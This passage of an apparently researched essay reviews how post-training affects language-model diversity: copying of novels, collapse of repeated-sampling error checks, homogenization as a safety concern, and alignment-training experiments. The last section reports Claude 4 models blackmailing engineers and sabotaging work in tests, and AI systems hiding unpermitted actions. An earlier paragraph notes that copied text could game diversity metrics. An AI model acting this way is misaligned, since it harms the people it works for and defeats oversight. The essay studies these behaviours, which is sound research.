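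Liu and colleagues also tested which kinds of fine-tuning text restore copying. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels led to about as much copying as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-generated stories led to only slightly more short matches than before fine-tuning and almost no long ones. They conclude that copying returns when the fine-tuning text overlaps with the pretraining text.

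This explanation is plausible but not yet established. The comparison used only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, and simple machine-written stories differ from Woolf's novels in style as well as in how familiar they are to the models. Literary prose of any kind might prompt a model to recall other literary prose. Fine-tuning on novels published after the models' pretraining ended would help separate the two explanations.

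The prompts may also affect how often models copy. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that every request asked for a particular author's style. Liu and colleagues gave no results for requests without that instruction, so it is unclear how often an ordinary writing assistant would copy.

Copying can also make a model's writing look more varied than it is. A passage from a published novel has few of an assistant's stock phrases and a high proportion of distinct n-grams. An AI detector would also classify it as human, as happened with most of the single-author excerpts. A model could therefore do well on all three tests by copying from books. Comparing its output with the fine-tuning text wouldn't be enough to catch this, because the copied passages can come from unrelated authors.

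Filters that check a model's output can block some copying, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to such filters. People who run an open model on their own computers don't have this protection unless they install a filter themselves.

### When ten answers agree

A model's mistakes can be harder to detect when its answers are all alike. One way to check an answer is to ask the model the same question several times. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing. This check works only if the model gives different answers when it is uncertain.

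Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The chance that ten samples all give the wrong answer is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so the samples nearly always disagree. If post-training sharpens the split to 95:5, that chance rises to about 60%, and the model looks certain even though it has gained no information about the answer.

In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), independent researcher Mingyi Liu measured how often this kind of agreement occurs. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters.

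| Model | Average number of groups | Questions with only one group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 7.27 | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 7.87 | 1.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO and RLVR | 9.31 | 0.5% |

When all ten answers to a question fall into one group, their semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. If this happens on every question, the score can't separate correct answers from errors. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, is then 0.5, the same as random guessing.

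Token probabilities still carry a little information in these cases, because a model may be uncertain about individual words even if its finished answers all agree. On the full benchmark of 790 questions, Liu found that the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions detected errors with an AUROC of 0.603 among questions with only one group, which is better than chance but still poor. Entropy worked better in school mathematics, with an AUROC of up to 0.724.

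The problem is real, but its size depends heavily on what counts as the same answer, and the difference between 9.26 and 3.58 exaggerates it. Grouping answers by shared characters measures wording more than meaning, so ten paraphrases of one claim can count as ten groups. When Liu grouped the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers by characters, 40% of the 790 questions had only one group. When he grouped them by embeddings, 79% did. When he used models that check whether answers imply each other, only 6–9% of the 200 questions had a single group.

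The share of questions with only one group of answers also fell as the limit on answer length rose. In a smaller test with 50 questions, it was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 and 8% with 200. Some of that drop occurs because longer texts have more room to differ. But short factual answers are common, and people may be especially likely to rely on them without checking further.

Errors may not be much easier to detect in a base model than in an instruction-tuned one. The base Qwen model's answers differed on nearly every question, with ten answers falling into an average of 9.26 groups. Its average entropy was 2.16, close to the maximum of log 10, or 2.30. Variety helps detect errors only if answers vary more on questions the model is likely to get wrong than on those it is likely to get right, and the comparison of base and instruction-tuned models doesn't test for that.

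Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT, but his evidence is mixed. In the Zephyr models, the share of questions with only one group rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO, but the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage. In the Tülu models, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. The Qwen model, which collapsed most, has no public SFT checkpoint to test.

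Post-training doesn't have to make repeated sampling useless as a check for mistakes. Tülu 3 had preference optimisation and still gave almost as many different answers as its base model. Training a model on varied prose wouldn't necessarily restore the check, though, because the model could word the same mistake in different ways. A measure based on shared characters might count those answers as disagreement, but the differences in wording wouldn't show that the answer is wrong.

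### Is sameness itself a safety problem?

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that AI safety research should treat the loss of diversity as a central concern. Models amplify the dominant patterns in their training data and suppress rare ones, but rare cases can be especially valuable. Outliers lead to scientific discoveries, the safety of autonomous cars depends on how they handle unusual situations, and many rare perspectives come from groups that historical records already neglect.

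The argument also covers long-term risks. People who rely on models that offer only a narrow range of stories and ideas may become less able to imagine alternatives or make sense of their own experiences. Each loss might be small, but together they could reduce human influence over culture and slow innovation.

Rios-Sialer accepts that "not all homogenization is bad" and gives toxicity as an example of something a model should consistently avoid. In the proposed framework, the people affected by a model therefore choose which features matter. Each output gets a score from 0 to 1 on every feature. The average over many outputs is the model's default, and an output's distance from that average measures how unusual it is.

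To illustrate the framework, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In some versions, the story had to continue from a given opening. Three other models judged about 200 stories for each version, and the table shows their average scores as percentages.

| Required opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
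| None | 1.7 | 72.6 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and her partner" | 0.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and his partner" | 86.7 | 11.6 | 68.3 | 19.9 |

Without a required opening, the model almost never wrote about a male nurse, although men make up a much larger share of real nurses than of the nurses in its stories. It also wrote about same-sex couples far more often when the nurse was male. The word "partner" can't explain this difference, because it appears in both openings. In some stories, the model made the nurse a woman after the words "his partner".

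This is good evidence of a stereotype in one model's stories but weaker evidence for the larger argument. The experiment used one prompt and one fairly old, small model. Without a base model for comparison, it can't show whether post-training caused the stereotype. It also didn't measure any effect on readers.

The claim that sameness narrows human thought has some indirect support. Sourati and colleagues found that human texts became more alike in complexity after models rewrote them, but this doesn't show that the writers' thinking changed. Testing the claim would require following people over time and comparing the ideas of those who use models heavily with the ideas of similar people who don't.

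The least convincing part of Rios-Sialer's argument is the step from similar answers to catastrophe. Rios-Sialer compares language models with social networks, whose recommendation algorithms have contributed to polarisation and, in some cases, violence. But those algorithms can show different groups very different material, so the harm may have come from dividing people rather than from showing everyone the same thing. A model that gave everyone similar answers might spread its errors widely, but that is a different danger and would need separate evidence.

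The argument is strongest when sameness removes something a particular group needs, such as a realistic range of characters or a correct answer for an unusual case. It applies less clearly to rhetorical habits, because a model could use fewer lists of three and still write every nurse as a woman. The framework could include style as a feature, but the experiment measured only gender and relationships.

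### Varied material in alignment training

Varied training material can also improve a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional tests. They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hadn't prepared the models for situations where they had tools and could act on their own.

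The obvious remedy was to train on dilemmas like those in the tests, using only responses in which the model behaved well. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
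| Similar dilemmas, with good ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas resembling the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The advice conversations were much less like the tests, because the user faced the ethical problem and the model only discussed it. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of automated checks, whereas training on the similar dilemmas improved the test results without making the model much safer elsewhere.

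Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI characters behaved well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many simply showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. In tests with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

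Another experiment made the reinforcement learning prompts more varied by adding longer instructions and descriptions of tools. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same. Behaviour on the tests still improved faster than with the simpler prompts, though the gain was small.

These experiments support training on varied situations and kinds of document, but not on varied values. The successful recipe presented many different problems and answered them all from one set of principles, which narrowed the range of the model's decisions. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each response to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

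One of their comparisons comes close to testing form separately from content. They converted the documents about the constitution into questions and answers, then trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents remembered the constitution better and invented fewer details about it, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. This shows that the format of training text can matter, but comparing two formats doesn't show whether a mixture of many would be better.

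A more recent assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

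Lindsey's account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct training generalised poorly. They evaluated their best methods on a limited set of tests, mostly with smaller models. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when they asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that it hadn't fully adopted the intended character. Lindsey's broader judgement about how such training works in practice is a good reason not to expect the improvements to carry over to every situation.

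Neither source tests the effect of varied style by itself. The stories and documents added new content about how an AI should behave, so their benefits may have little to do with style. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same ethical advice, written in one style for the first copy and in many styles for the second, and then compare how often each misbehaves in unfamiliar situations.
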